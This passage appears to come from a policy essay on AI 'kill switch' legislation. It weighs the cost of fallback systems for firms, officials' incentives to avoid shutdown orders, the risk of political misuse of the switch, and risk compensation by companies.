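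Firms have little reason to pay for fallbacks to their AI systems. Suppose a fallback costs a bank $2 million a year and would save it $50 million in a month-long shutdown. If the bank thinks the chance of such a shutdown is 2% a year, the fallback saves it only $1 million a year on average, so the bank doesn't buy it. If thousands of firms make the same choice, a shutdown becomes so expensive that no government wants to order one.

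The fallback would also save the bank money during ordinary outages, and savings of $1.5 million a year would make it worth buying. But most AI outages last hours, and a bank can get through those with a much cheaper backup than it would need for a month without AI. Governments would probably have to subsidize the additional backup or require it, as they required large banks to write living wills.

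Officials who must weigh the disruption from a shutdown can use that duty as an excuse never to act, since they can always find a hospital that would suffer or ask for another study. Removing the duty would be reckless, because a shutdown could then black out a city by mistake. It would be better to make officials record the danger of leaving a system running as well as the harm from stopping it, and to set a date on which a restriction takes effect unless someone signs a decision against it. Lieu's bill would require a report to Congress when the department issues an order but not when it decides against one, so an official would have less to explain after leaving a dangerous model running than after stopping it.

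An off switch is also easier to misuse if using it does little economic damage. A government could threaten to switch off a company it disliked, or use American models to pressure other countries. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments were increasingly wary of Washington's control over the models they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". Hackers might also try to trigger the switch. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes an extreme position against a mandatory switch, claiming that it would cause doomsday.

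The US government showed in June that it could take a leading model offline without any new law, so refusing to write rules won't prevent misuse of that power. Rules can at least specify the grounds for an order and allow an appeal, though the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't repeal the export controls that officials used against Fable 5. Fallbacks also protect users, whether or not an order is justified. A US order would do much less harm to a foreign bank that can switch to another model in an afternoon. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require much more intrusive measures.

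The last objection is that a reliable switch will encourage companies to take more risks. Some of the bill's supporters present this as a benefit. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and "deploy into higher-stakes markets". If a switch halved the chance of disaster in each use, but companies put AI into three times as many dangerous jobs in response, the total risk would rise by half.

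In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued that car safety rules would lead protected drivers to drive more recklessly. Most later research has found that seat belts save lives overall. But reckless drivers risk their own lives, while an AI company's shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Regulators could reduce the temptation by ignoring the switch when they decide whether a model is safe enough for a hospital or a power station. A company would then have to show that the model was safe enough even if nobody managed to turn it off in time.
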